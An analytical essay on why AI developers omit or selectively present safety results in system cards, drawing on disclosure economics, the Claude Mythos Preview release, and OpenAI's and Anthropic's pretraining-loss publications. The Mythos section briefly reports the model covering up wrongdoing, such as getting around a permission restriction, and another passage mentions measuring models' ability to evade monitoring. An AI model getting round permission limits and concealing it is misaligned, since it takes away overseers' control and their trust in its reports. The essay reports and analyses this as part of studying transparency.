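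Smith points out that the cost of disclosure leaves companies worse off as a group, because disclosure raises or lowers readers' opinions of individual companies without changing the average. In the example with evenly spread scores, 80% of developers pay 10 each to publish, and the average developer ends up with 42. If they could all commit to publishing nothing, the average would be 50. Careful and careless developers alike might therefore favour an industry custom of saying little. The public need not share that preference, since information that helps a developer's rivals may benefit everyone else.

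Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, notes that proprietary costs may fall over time, which lowers the threshold for disclosure. If the cost drops from 10 to 4, the threshold drops from 20 to 8, and developers with scores between 8 and 20 publish results they previously withheld. For example, a company might describe a weakness in its safeguards after fixing it. A result that appears a year late is some evidence that the developer had a real reason to wait, although the delay may also have spared it criticism when the model was new.

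According to Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia later showed that companies withhold less when their information is more precise, because withholding it then does them more damage. Many AI safety tests are imprecise, and a developer with a rough estimate of whether a model could help someone build a weapon loses less by keeping it private than a developer with a well-established score.

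### When there may be nothing to publish

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet even about information that would not help a competitor, such as forecasts of annual earnings. In the model that grew out of this paper, as Smith describes it, investors do not know whether a manager has any information. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and appear to have none.

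To see the effect on safety tests, suppose that publishing is free again but only half of developers have run the test. Out of 200 developers, 100 have no score, and readers would expect them to average 50. The other 100 have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If those below T stay silent, there are T of them, and they average T/2. The average score of all the silent developers is then

(100 × 50 + T × T/2) / (100 + T).

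A developer at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this average must equal T. Multiplying out gives 5,000 + T²/2 = 100T + T², or T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0. The positive solution is T ≈ 41.4.

About 41 of the 100 developers that ran the test withhold their scores, and a reader can't tell them apart from the 100 that didn't run it. Only 29% of the silent developers are hiding a result, so the reader should think it more likely than not that a silent developer has none, and should lower the estimated score only from 50 to about 41.

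Readers can infer more from silence when they are more confident that a result exists, though unravelling returns only slowly. If a share p of developers has no result, the threshold is 100√p / (1 + √p), and a share 1 − √p of the silent developers is hiding a result.

| Developers that have run the test | Those that ran it stay silent below | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
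| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

Even if only one developer in a hundred has no result, those scoring below 9 can still hide their scores by staying silent, but silence damages them much more than it did when half the industry had not run the test. Safety frameworks are therefore useful even if no one enforces them. A developer that has publicly committed to running a test cannot as easily pass for one that never ran it, so readers can infer more from a later gap in its system card.

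The two obstacles can also occur together. If half of developers have run the test and publishing costs 10, the threshold for publishing rises to about 52. More than half of those with a result stay silent, including some with scores slightly above average. A silent developer's expected score is about 42, not far below the average of 50. A reader who treats every silence as an admission of a bad score will be wrong most of the time.

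Smith gives some guidance on which explanation fits which setting. Companies that redact contracts they must file with American regulators clearly know what the contracts contain, so harm from disclosure is the more likely reason for their silence. The model in which the evidence may not exist fits a biotechnology company running a clinical trial, which may have no result yet and, if a patent protects its drug, may have little to fear from competitors.

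OpenAI knew how it had built GPT-4's training dataset when it left the details out of its technical report, so a lack of information cannot explain the omission. The same is true of the appendix that Anthropic removed from its February risk report. By contrast, when a system card has nothing on whether users become emotionally dependent on a model, outsiders may not know whether the company studied the question.

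### Whether readers are suspicious enough

Unravelling also fails if readers are too trusting. Suppose that publishing is free and every developer has a score, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Half of readers always assume that a silent developer scores 50. The other half correctly reason that only developers scoring below some threshold T stay silent, so they assume T/2. A developer that cares about its average reputation will stay silent if its score is below the average of those two guesses, so T = (50 + T/2)/2, or about 33. A third of developers therefore stay silent, even though half of readers interpret silence correctly.

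In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or stayed silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom expected, silence would first suggest 3, the average, so senders with a 4 or 5 would reveal it. That would leave 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so senders with a 3 would reveal it too. Senders with a 2 would then do the same, so a receiver who met silence should guess 1.

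The senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would respond, and on average they were right. Their silence was therefore more a reasonable response to receivers who were too generous than a failure to understand the game.

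Players showed this excess trust when they did not get repeated feedback, and readers of system cards also get little feedback. Unlike the players, though, many of these readers are specialists who compare cards from several companies and can discuss a suspicious gap with one another. The experiment is therefore better evidence about customers who glance at a card than about researchers who study it.

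Salad dressing provides a test with real products. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), by the economist Alan Mathios, compares supermarket sales before and after a 1990 American law made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not, as the theory predicts for the best products. But the theory also predicts labels on fairly fatty dressings, to show that they were not the fattiest. And after labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly, which should not have happened if shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles.

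The fall in sales agrees with the laboratory result, though it isn't conclusive, because Americans' attitudes to fat may have been changing anyway. But the conditions here favoured unravelling, since labels are cheap to print, the manufacturer can easily measure the fat in the bottle, and anyone with a laboratory can check the figure. AI safety results meet each of these conditions less well.

The theory is also wrong in the opposite direction. Smith notes that company managers often volunteer bad news, and that a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma found that voluntary disclosure models could not explain how often they do it. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if they reveal a problem late. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and blackmail is an example of an AI developer volunteering bad news. If some developers publish their bad results, fewer of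 the silent ones are hiding any, so readers should be a little less suspicious of silence than the simple models imply.

### Finding the reason for an omission

A result may be missing from a system card because the developer never ran the test, the result was bad, publication would help attackers or rivals, lawyers objected, or nobody asked for it. Developers sometimes explain their omissions in interviews, but a developer hiding a bad result has good reason to give a more respectable explanation. Other evidence can help distinguish these possibilities.

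#### The developer never ran the test

A developer's earlier documents are the best guide to what its silence about a test means. If it published results from the same test for its previous model, it has the staff and software to run the test again. If its safety framework requires the test, it has said it will run it. A developer is also less likely to overlook a cheap, standard test than one that needs months of work by biologists. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list a lack of resources among the obstacles to reporting safety information. That excuse is more plausible for a small company than for one that publishes hundreds of pages on other risks.

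A developer may have no safety result to disclose because it expected a bad one and avoided testing so that it wouldn't have to report it. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to publish safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously at all. Avoiding a test could be a worse sign of a developer's safety posture than withholding a bad result, because a developer that ran the test at least gave itself the chance to fix the problem.

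#### The result was bad

When a developer doesn't report a test result, outsiders can often run the test themselves once the model is public. If they get a poor result, the developer probably did too, provided it ran the test. But its result may have differed if it tested an earlier version, or one without the public version's safeguards.

If, over several releases, a company reports a test when its models do well on it and omits it when they do badly, the natural explanation is that it is hiding the bad results. If it omits the test however well its models do, it more likely has a general reason, such as a belief that the test has become too easy. If the company announced the omission before it had the results, the decision cannot have been a reaction to them.

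#### Publication would help attackers or rivals

The explanation that disclosure would be harmful becomes much weaker if competitors publish the same item and suffer no obvious harm. It is also weaker if the developer could have published a safe version. For example, detailed instructions for getting a model to help with a biological weapon would be dangerous to release, but saying whether the model passed a safety test for this usually would not be, so the danger usually doesn't explain why a developer would withhold the result.

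In tests of dangerous abilities, the worst results are often also the most hazardous to publish. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, that is a bad result for safety, and describing the flaws would help criminals. Verrecchia's simple model assumes that disclosure costs the same whatever the result, so it understates how strongly the motive to hide bad results can coincide with the motive to prevent harm. A reader who sees only a missing section cannot tell these motives apart.

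Confidential disclosure can help show why a developer is silent in public. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers give information about risks and safeguards to governments, independent experts and other participating developers, but share commercially sensitive details of how they built their models only with governments. A developer worried about attackers could accept this arrangement. One worried about rivals might tell officials but not other companies. If a developer refused to tell anyone, fear of embarrassment or legal exposure would become a more likely reason for its silence.

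A safety warning can also reveal to rivals that a company is ahead. In the model in Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), more advanced laboratories withhold evidence of danger more often for this reason.

#### Lawyers objected

Legal caution tends to follow outside events, such as a lawsuit or the start of an investigation. If a company removes several unrelated subjects from its documents soon after such an event, it has probably taken legal advice, particularly if it also removes favourable results. Altman reportedly objected to Toner's paper while OpenAI was under investigation, which shows how legal concerns can affect what people at a company feel free to publish.

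Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, rules that protect companies from liability for what they report. If a government introduced one and a developer still would not report, fear of liability would no longer be a good explanation. They also suggest removing developers' names from some of the information before sharing it with other companies and experts. A company that would contribute results anonymously but not under its own name is more likely to be protecting its reputation than a trade secret.

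#### Nobody asked

In Milgrom's model, the buyer notices when the salesman leaves something out. Readers of a system card may not notice an omission, especially if the subject is new and no developer has ever covered it. In that case, the developer loses nothing by staying silent, and its silence may not reflect any decision.

The obvious way to find out why a developer omitted a figure is to ask for it. A developer that promptly supplies the figure probably had no strong reason to withhold it. If it refuses to answer a specific public question, oversight no longer explains its silence, though it may still have a legitimate reason. Smith cites a 2021 study by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, who found that managers sometimes decline to answer questions on conference calls about amounts of money, places and times. The researchers attributed this to a wish to protect proprietary information. The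 most useful question to ask an AI developer is whether it ran the test at all. A truthful answer reveals little to rivals or attackers, and it stops the developer from hiding a bad result among tests it never ran.

#### Combining the clues

One of these observations rarely settles the matter, but Bayes' rule shows how several can add up. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a reader considers the five explanations equally likely and then learns that rivals publish the missing result. The reader would expect rivals to do so in 60% of cases where the developer never ran the test, 70% where the result was bad, 40% where lawyers objected, and 10% for each of the other two explanations. Outsiders then run the test and get a poor result, which the reader would expect 90% of the time if the developer was hiding a bad result and 30% of the time otherwise.

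| Explanation | At first | After learning that rivals publish it | After outsiders get a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ran the test | 20% | 32% | 18% |
| Bad result | 20% | 37% | 64% |
| Would help attackers or rivals | 20% | 5% | 3% |
| Lawyers objected | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Nobody asked | 20% | 5% | 3% |

The rivals' behaviour makes two of the innocent explanations unlikely, but it barely distinguishes a developer that hid a bad result from one that never ran the test. The outside test distinguishes them much better, and leaves an 18% probability that the developer never ran the test. If the developer did run it, it probably released the model knowing about the poor result, so it matters less whether it kept quiet out of embarrassment or on legal advice.

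## Disclosures that rivals and investors also read

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, sellers have only buyers to persuade, and Verrecchia's model represents rivals only as a fixed cost of publishing. An AI developer's disclosures reach a wider mix of readers. Suppose a developer reports that its new model can find unknown flaws in a popular operating system and write programs that exploit them. The people who maintain that system learn that they need to find and fix its flaws quickly. Companies shopping for software tools learn that the model is excellent at programming. Rivals learn that the developer may have pulled ahead, and so do investors, who may also have securities filings to go on.

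A warning that an AI can find security flaws also advertises that skill to rivals and investors, whatever the developer intends, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in. A company that only wanted attention could publish the same warning, so readers have to look at what else the company published and what it gave up.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It was the first model for which Anthropic wrote a system card without putting the model on general sale. In Anthropic's tests, the model had independently found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. According to the University of Maryland paper, the goal was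 to let defenders get ahead before less responsible organisations had equally capable models.

The safety reading treats that goal as sincere, and there is good evidence that the danger was real. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

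Landolt and colleagues also explain why a developer might prefer early access for defenders to general release or complete secrecy. In their game, an attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Each side attempts one step per round, and a better AI model makes each step more likely to succeed. The attacker has the advantage of fewer steps, and keeps it if neither side gets a new model or if both get it at once and speed up together. Only early access for defenders leaves attackers a generation behind for a while. The game's numbers are uncertain because they depend on a panel of language models' estimates of each model's abilities, but the reasoning fits what Anthropic did.

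OpenAI's Sam Altman read Anthropic's presentation differently, calling it fear-based marketing in an interview with the podcaster Ashlee Vance. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI under the control of a few people.

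The card gives this reading some support. In the abstract, Anthropic reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores before it mentions any danger. The chapter on hacking, the main reason for restricting the model, is seven pages long, although Anthropic put more detail in a separate technical post. General ability and staff impressions of the model take up 35 pages, including results from a mathematics olympiad, which would add little to a warning for software maintainers. Anthropic said it wanted to document the model and learn from it while preparing the next models for general release. That is reasonable, but it also means that the card previewed future products.

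Other parts of the card look less like advertising. Anthropic devoted about 90 pages to whether the model behaves as intended. It described cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing, such as getting around a permission restriction. It also warned that its current methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic behaviour in much more advanced systems. Customers who want a reliable assistant would not enjoy reading this. But if Altman is right that fear sells, alarming admissions hurt Anthropic less than they would hurt an ordinary manufacturer.

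In a footnote, Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* objected to reading this as proof that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous model, and suggested that Anthropic had limited access because it saw a specific threat, not because it thought the model too powerful in general. Either way, the footnote is informative, because a company reveals more about its priorities by restricting a model without having promised to than by keeping a promise. But since no rule dictated the decision, Anthropic was also free to consider what would be good for business.

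Altman was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI competes with Anthropic. According to Ding, OpenAI had been running its own restricted-access cybersecurity programme since February and expanded it soon after Anthropic's announcement. Altman has also issued graver warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and notes that in 2023 he signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. If he meant those warnings, then someone can believe a technology is dangerous and still run a company that profits from it, and this may be true of Anthropic's leaders too.

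The two readings are compatible, and Anthropic's conduct in April mostly served both motives. Restricting access protected the public and made the model seem extraordinary. The motives conflicted over the sales Anthropic gave up, but the size of that loss is hard to judge, since a company that expects to sell a safer version soon may only be postponing those sales. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone in June. A reader trying to understand Anthropic's approach to safety would learn more from a case in which the safe choice also made the company look ordinary.

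### How a warning can make a rival speed up

Altman's complaint concerns customers, but a warning can also affect rivals. The economic model in Ding's paper has two laboratories. The first has tested its AI model and privately knows whether it found proof of a dangerous ability, whether its research is advanced, and how burdensome it would be to have a report checked by outsiders and remove hazardous details from it. If it has proof, it can warn the public or stay silent. A warning proves that the danger exists but contains nothing about the laboratory's progress. The rival laboratory sees only whether the first has issued a warning, then either keeps to its schedule or accelerates its next research effort.

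The rival gains more by accelerating if the first laboratory is advanced, because it then has a valuable lead to contest. Confirmed danger gives the rival more to lose by accelerating, since an accident would hurt both companies. After a warning, the rival therefore accelerates only if it believes the first laboratory is advanced with probability at least u.

The first laboratory gets a reward b for warning, which includes the benefit of a safer industry, since defenders act on the warning, and any benefit from outsiders, such as good publicity. The laboratory bears the reporting cost. If the rival accelerates, the first laboratory also loses K<sub>H</sub> if it is advanced or K<sub>L</sub> if it is not. K<sub>H</sub> is larger because an advanced laboratory has a larger lead to lose.

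Suppose 100 laboratories have found proof of danger. The advanced share, q, is 0.6, so 60 are advanced and 40 are not. Let u = 0.5, K<sub>H</sub> = 2 and K<sub>L</sub> = 1. Reporting costs are spread evenly from 0 to C = 6, and the reward b is 2.

The only stable outcome is that rivals respond to warnings by accelerating some of the time. If they never accelerated, every laboratory with a reporting cost below 2 would warn, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories. Rivals benefit from accelerating when that share is above 50%, so they would start to do so. If they always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would lose as much from warning as it gained, 2 in each case, so none would warn. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and rivals would have no reason to accelerate.

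If x is the probability that a rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory warns when its reporting cost is below b − 2x, and a less advanced one when its cost is below b − x. Ding's formula for x is

x = b/b†, where b† = K<sub>H</sub> + (1 − q)u(K<sub>H</sub> − K<sub>L</sub>)/(q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4.

When b = 2, x is 0.5. Advanced laboratories then warn if their cost is below 1, and other laboratories warn if theirs is below 1.5. With the same proof of danger, a laboratory with a cost of 1.2 would therefore warn if its research was behind and stay silent if it was ahead.

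| | Reward b = 2 | Reward b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn, out of 60 | 10 | 15 |
| Other laboratories that warn, out of 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Share of all 100 that warn | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Raising the reward to 3 produces 50% more warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to respond to each one by accelerating. If the rival's behaviour did not change, the extra reward would draw in proportionally more of the advanced laboratories. They would then send about 55% of warnings, and the rival would do better by accelerating. The rival therefore accelerates more often, which discourages advanced laboratories until they again send half of the warnings. The number of warnings followed by acceleration rises from 10 to 22.5 per 100 laboratories, but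 an observer who checked only whether warnings were accurate and who sent them would see nothing wrong.

This can turn a helpful warning into a harmful one. Suppose each warning lowers the probability of a serious accident by 3 percentage points, because defenders act on it, and each acceleration raises that probability by 5 points. The net effect of the average warning is then to lower the probability by 0.5 points at b = 2 but raise it by 0.75 points at b = 3.

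Ding proves that this cannot happen if the laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory. Such a laboratory would go to the trouble of reporting only if the warning did more good than the rival's reaction did harm. The proof no longer holds if the laboratory also benefits from publicity, subsidies or the safe harbours that Kolt and colleagues suggest. This matters for Altman's accusation because, if Anthropic expected its announcement to win customers, its willingness to publish does not prove that publishing made anyone safer, even if the warning was entirely true.

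A confidential channel to defenders reduces the problem. If laboratories can warn publicly for a reward of 3 or report privately for 2.4, then by Ding's formulas 36 of the 100 warn publicly and 6, all of them advanced, report privately. Total reports rise from 30 to 42, and the chance that a public warning leads to acceleration drops from 0.75 to 0.30.

The model also helps in interpreting silence. A laboratory might keep quiet partly for safety, because an accident becomes more likely when its rival speeds up. In Ding's equations, however, this added danger counts equally for both kinds of laboratory, so advanced laboratories withhold more often only because they have more to lose commercially.

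No one has tested the model, and its numbers are illustrative. It assumes a single rival that knows the odds, only two levels of progress, and a lead that the rival could still overcome. If the lead were out of reach, news of it could discourage the rival instead. Most importantly, a warning in the model contains no direct information about progress, whereas Anthropic published benchmark scores with its warning in April. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The clearest sign that news of progress changes what a rival does is that OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

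### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI chose to tell its rivals about its progress directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of such values over a large body of text.

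overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Converted back into probabilities, these losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI had measured for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

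Pachocki said he wanted to give developers a common measure on which to base safety standards. He proposed that companies adopt shared limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that each company not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He admitted that publishing the data "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the need for shared standards more urgent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thanks OpenAI for accepting a real disadvantage.

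The post could also serve OpenAI's commercial interests. Pachocki wrote that further transformative abilities should follow at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and that an avalanche of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027, which would encourage investors and job applicants. The timing also helped OpenAI. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. If OpenAI had published the record a year earlier, it would have shown that the company had stalled. By November 2026, that flat stretch made the recent improvement look more dramatic.

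People disagree about how dramatic the fall was. On LessWrong, gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the steep fall was catching up. Broader capability indices show no comparable break, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR's tentative explanation, described in the same report, is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers.

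The proposal for limits is weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the publication, because a company can propose limits without accepting any that would slow it down. The proposal also conflicts somewhat with the data. If Ding is right that rivals speed up when they think a competitor has a lead worth contesting, a graph of rapid progress could hasten the race that the limits are meant to slow. A limit that OpenAI adopted alone would be more convincing, because it would hold the company back whether or not others followed.

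### Anthropic's reply

Commentators soon called on Anthropic to do the same. Mowshowitz asked it to publish its own figures or explain why the measure was a poor one, and it did both on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, released Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and gave three objections to using loss as a limit. He argued that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches them to solve problems and behave as assistants. He also argued that developers could manipulate the figure by changing how they train or measure a model, and that a limit on loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

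Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, support the first objection. The table shows scores on AECI, a capability index on which higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

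Outside evidence supports this. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the most capable open-weight models. If models from the most advanced companies behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, limiting how low loss can go could at most halve the speed of progress.

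Sound objections reveal little about motive, because a company would point out these flaws whether it wanted better limits or none. Kaplan's alternative is somewhat more informative. He proposes tracking general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, all together. Limits based on these would be harder to satisfy by manipulating a single number, but companies would have more to argue about before agreeing on them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives the company's own figures for AI's share of its research, its oversight of AI agents and its use of computing power. Each company has thus recommended measures for which it had data ready. They may have done so for convenience, but a developer can also choose measures that make it look good.

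Anthropic's loss curve is weaker evidence of its priorities than OpenAI's curve was of OpenAI's, because Anthropic published after a rival had gone first and commentators had asked for the figures, when silence would have attracted attention. According to oaoage, Kaplan also notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Rivals therefore learned how quickly Anthropic was improving, but not exactly how far ahead or behind it was.

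A month earlier, Anthropic had been more protective of what rivals might learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This proprietary cost resembles the one Pachocki decided to accept 17 days later. But competitors can learn from a loss curve how well a company is doing, while they might learn from evidence inside its research how to do as well, so the two decisions do not show that OpenAI was more willing to make sacrifices for safety. METR had also secured the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that the evidence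 exists and that someone outside the company has seen it, which they seldom know about a gap in a system card.

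## How a report can be accurate and still selective

A redaction shows readers that something is missing, but most of the selection in a system card happens earlier, when staff decide which test to run, how to run it, which version of the model to use and what to print beside the score. Through what economists call selective disclosure, a developer can report every number truthfully and still leave readers with the wrong impression.

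### The choices behind a virology score

OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the company's Safety Advisory Group judged o3 to be below the "High" danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The biological evidence included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. o3 scored 59%, the same as o1, an older OpenAI model.

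OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compare the two formats. In the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have been too easy to show the difference between them. A reader of OpenAI's system card could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. But SecureBio published its recommendation after the card came out, so the choice of format is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to mislead readers.

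Developers also choose how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation. Models do better with suitable tools, clear instructions and several attempts. A model that solves a task 15% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.80). Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind first gave a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. It also reports that when other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

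Weak elicitation makes a model look safer on tests of dangerous abilities but less impressive on tests used in advertising, so a developer has a commercial reason to try harder on the advertised tests. Readers can look for uneven effort by comparing the number of attempts a model gets on different tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI reported whether a model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts at hacking tasks, but often gave it a single attempt at self-improvement tasks.

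The model a developer tests may also differ from the one it releases. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* says the company used a near-final version for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, and for two tests of persuasion. OpenAI judged that the results still held for the final version. Safeguards can make a bigger difference than such late changes. A model that refuses dangerous questions will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, but anyone who gets round the refusals can still obtain that knowledge. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic and OpenAI therefore tested versions without these safeguards.

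Developers often use other AI models to mark the answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used three AI judges on a safety benchmark and found that differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the result, while the wording of the prompts accounted for less than 1%.

A score means little without something to compare it with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of other Gemini models, which showed progress but not how dangerous the model was. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had faced a harder format on one test.

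### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure ability

Developers choose which safety benchmarks to feature, and scores on some of them rise whenever a model becomes more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) measured how closely safety benchmark scores tracked the general ability of dozens of chat models and the computing power used to train them, and found that many of the correlations were high. A company can show steady "safety progress" on a highly correlated benchmark just by training larger models.

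Suppose scores on an honesty benchmark usually rise by 10 points with each step up in general ability. A developer releases a model one step more capable than its last and announces a gain of 12 points. Greater ability would usually account for 10 of those points, so only 2 could reflect additional work on honesty. The announcement would be accurate, but a reader who credited all 12 points to the safety team would be wrong.

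A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. If more capable models make fewer false statements, their users benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Scores on tests of dangerous ability, such as the virology test, should be expected to rise with general ability, and a high score is a warning sign. Their method is most useful for judging claims that a company has made its models safer, because it separates the results of deliberate effort from a side effect of greater general ability.

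### The best of several tries

A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the highest score. Suppose five versions are equally good, and each score has an independent random error that is equally likely to raise or lower it. The highest score is too high unless all five errors lower the scores, so the probability that it is too high is 1 − (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 97%.

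The average size of the overstatement depends on the spread of the errors. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n scores will on average exceed the true value by σ × e<sub>n</sub>, where

e<sub>n</sub> = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)<sup>n−1</sup> dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a single error falls below x. The formula weights each possible value x by the chance that one of the n errors lands there while the others all fall below it, then adds up the results. For five versions, it gives 1.16.

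The last column below shows this for a 100-question test on which every version's true score is 50%, so the standard deviation is 5 percentage points.

| Versions tested | Average excess in standard deviations | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 55.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 60.0% |

Likewise, a developer that wanted its model to look harmless could publish the lowest of five scores on a test of dangerous ability, which would average 44.2%. In either case, retesting the chosen version on new questions would remove the bias, because luck in the first round does not carry over.

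The table overstates the effect for versions that answer the same questions, because their errors are correlated. A correlation of ρ multiplies the excess by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, show that ρ can be hard to determine. In one family of related models, it was 0.90 across the pooled questions but 0.46 for the averaged score that the leaderboard used for ranking. With five versions, the excess of 5.8 points would fall to 1.8 using the first correlation and 4.3 using the second. The second is the relevant one because it applies to the published score. Yang and Chen estimate that 27 related versions call for as much statistical caution as 5 to 19 independent ones.

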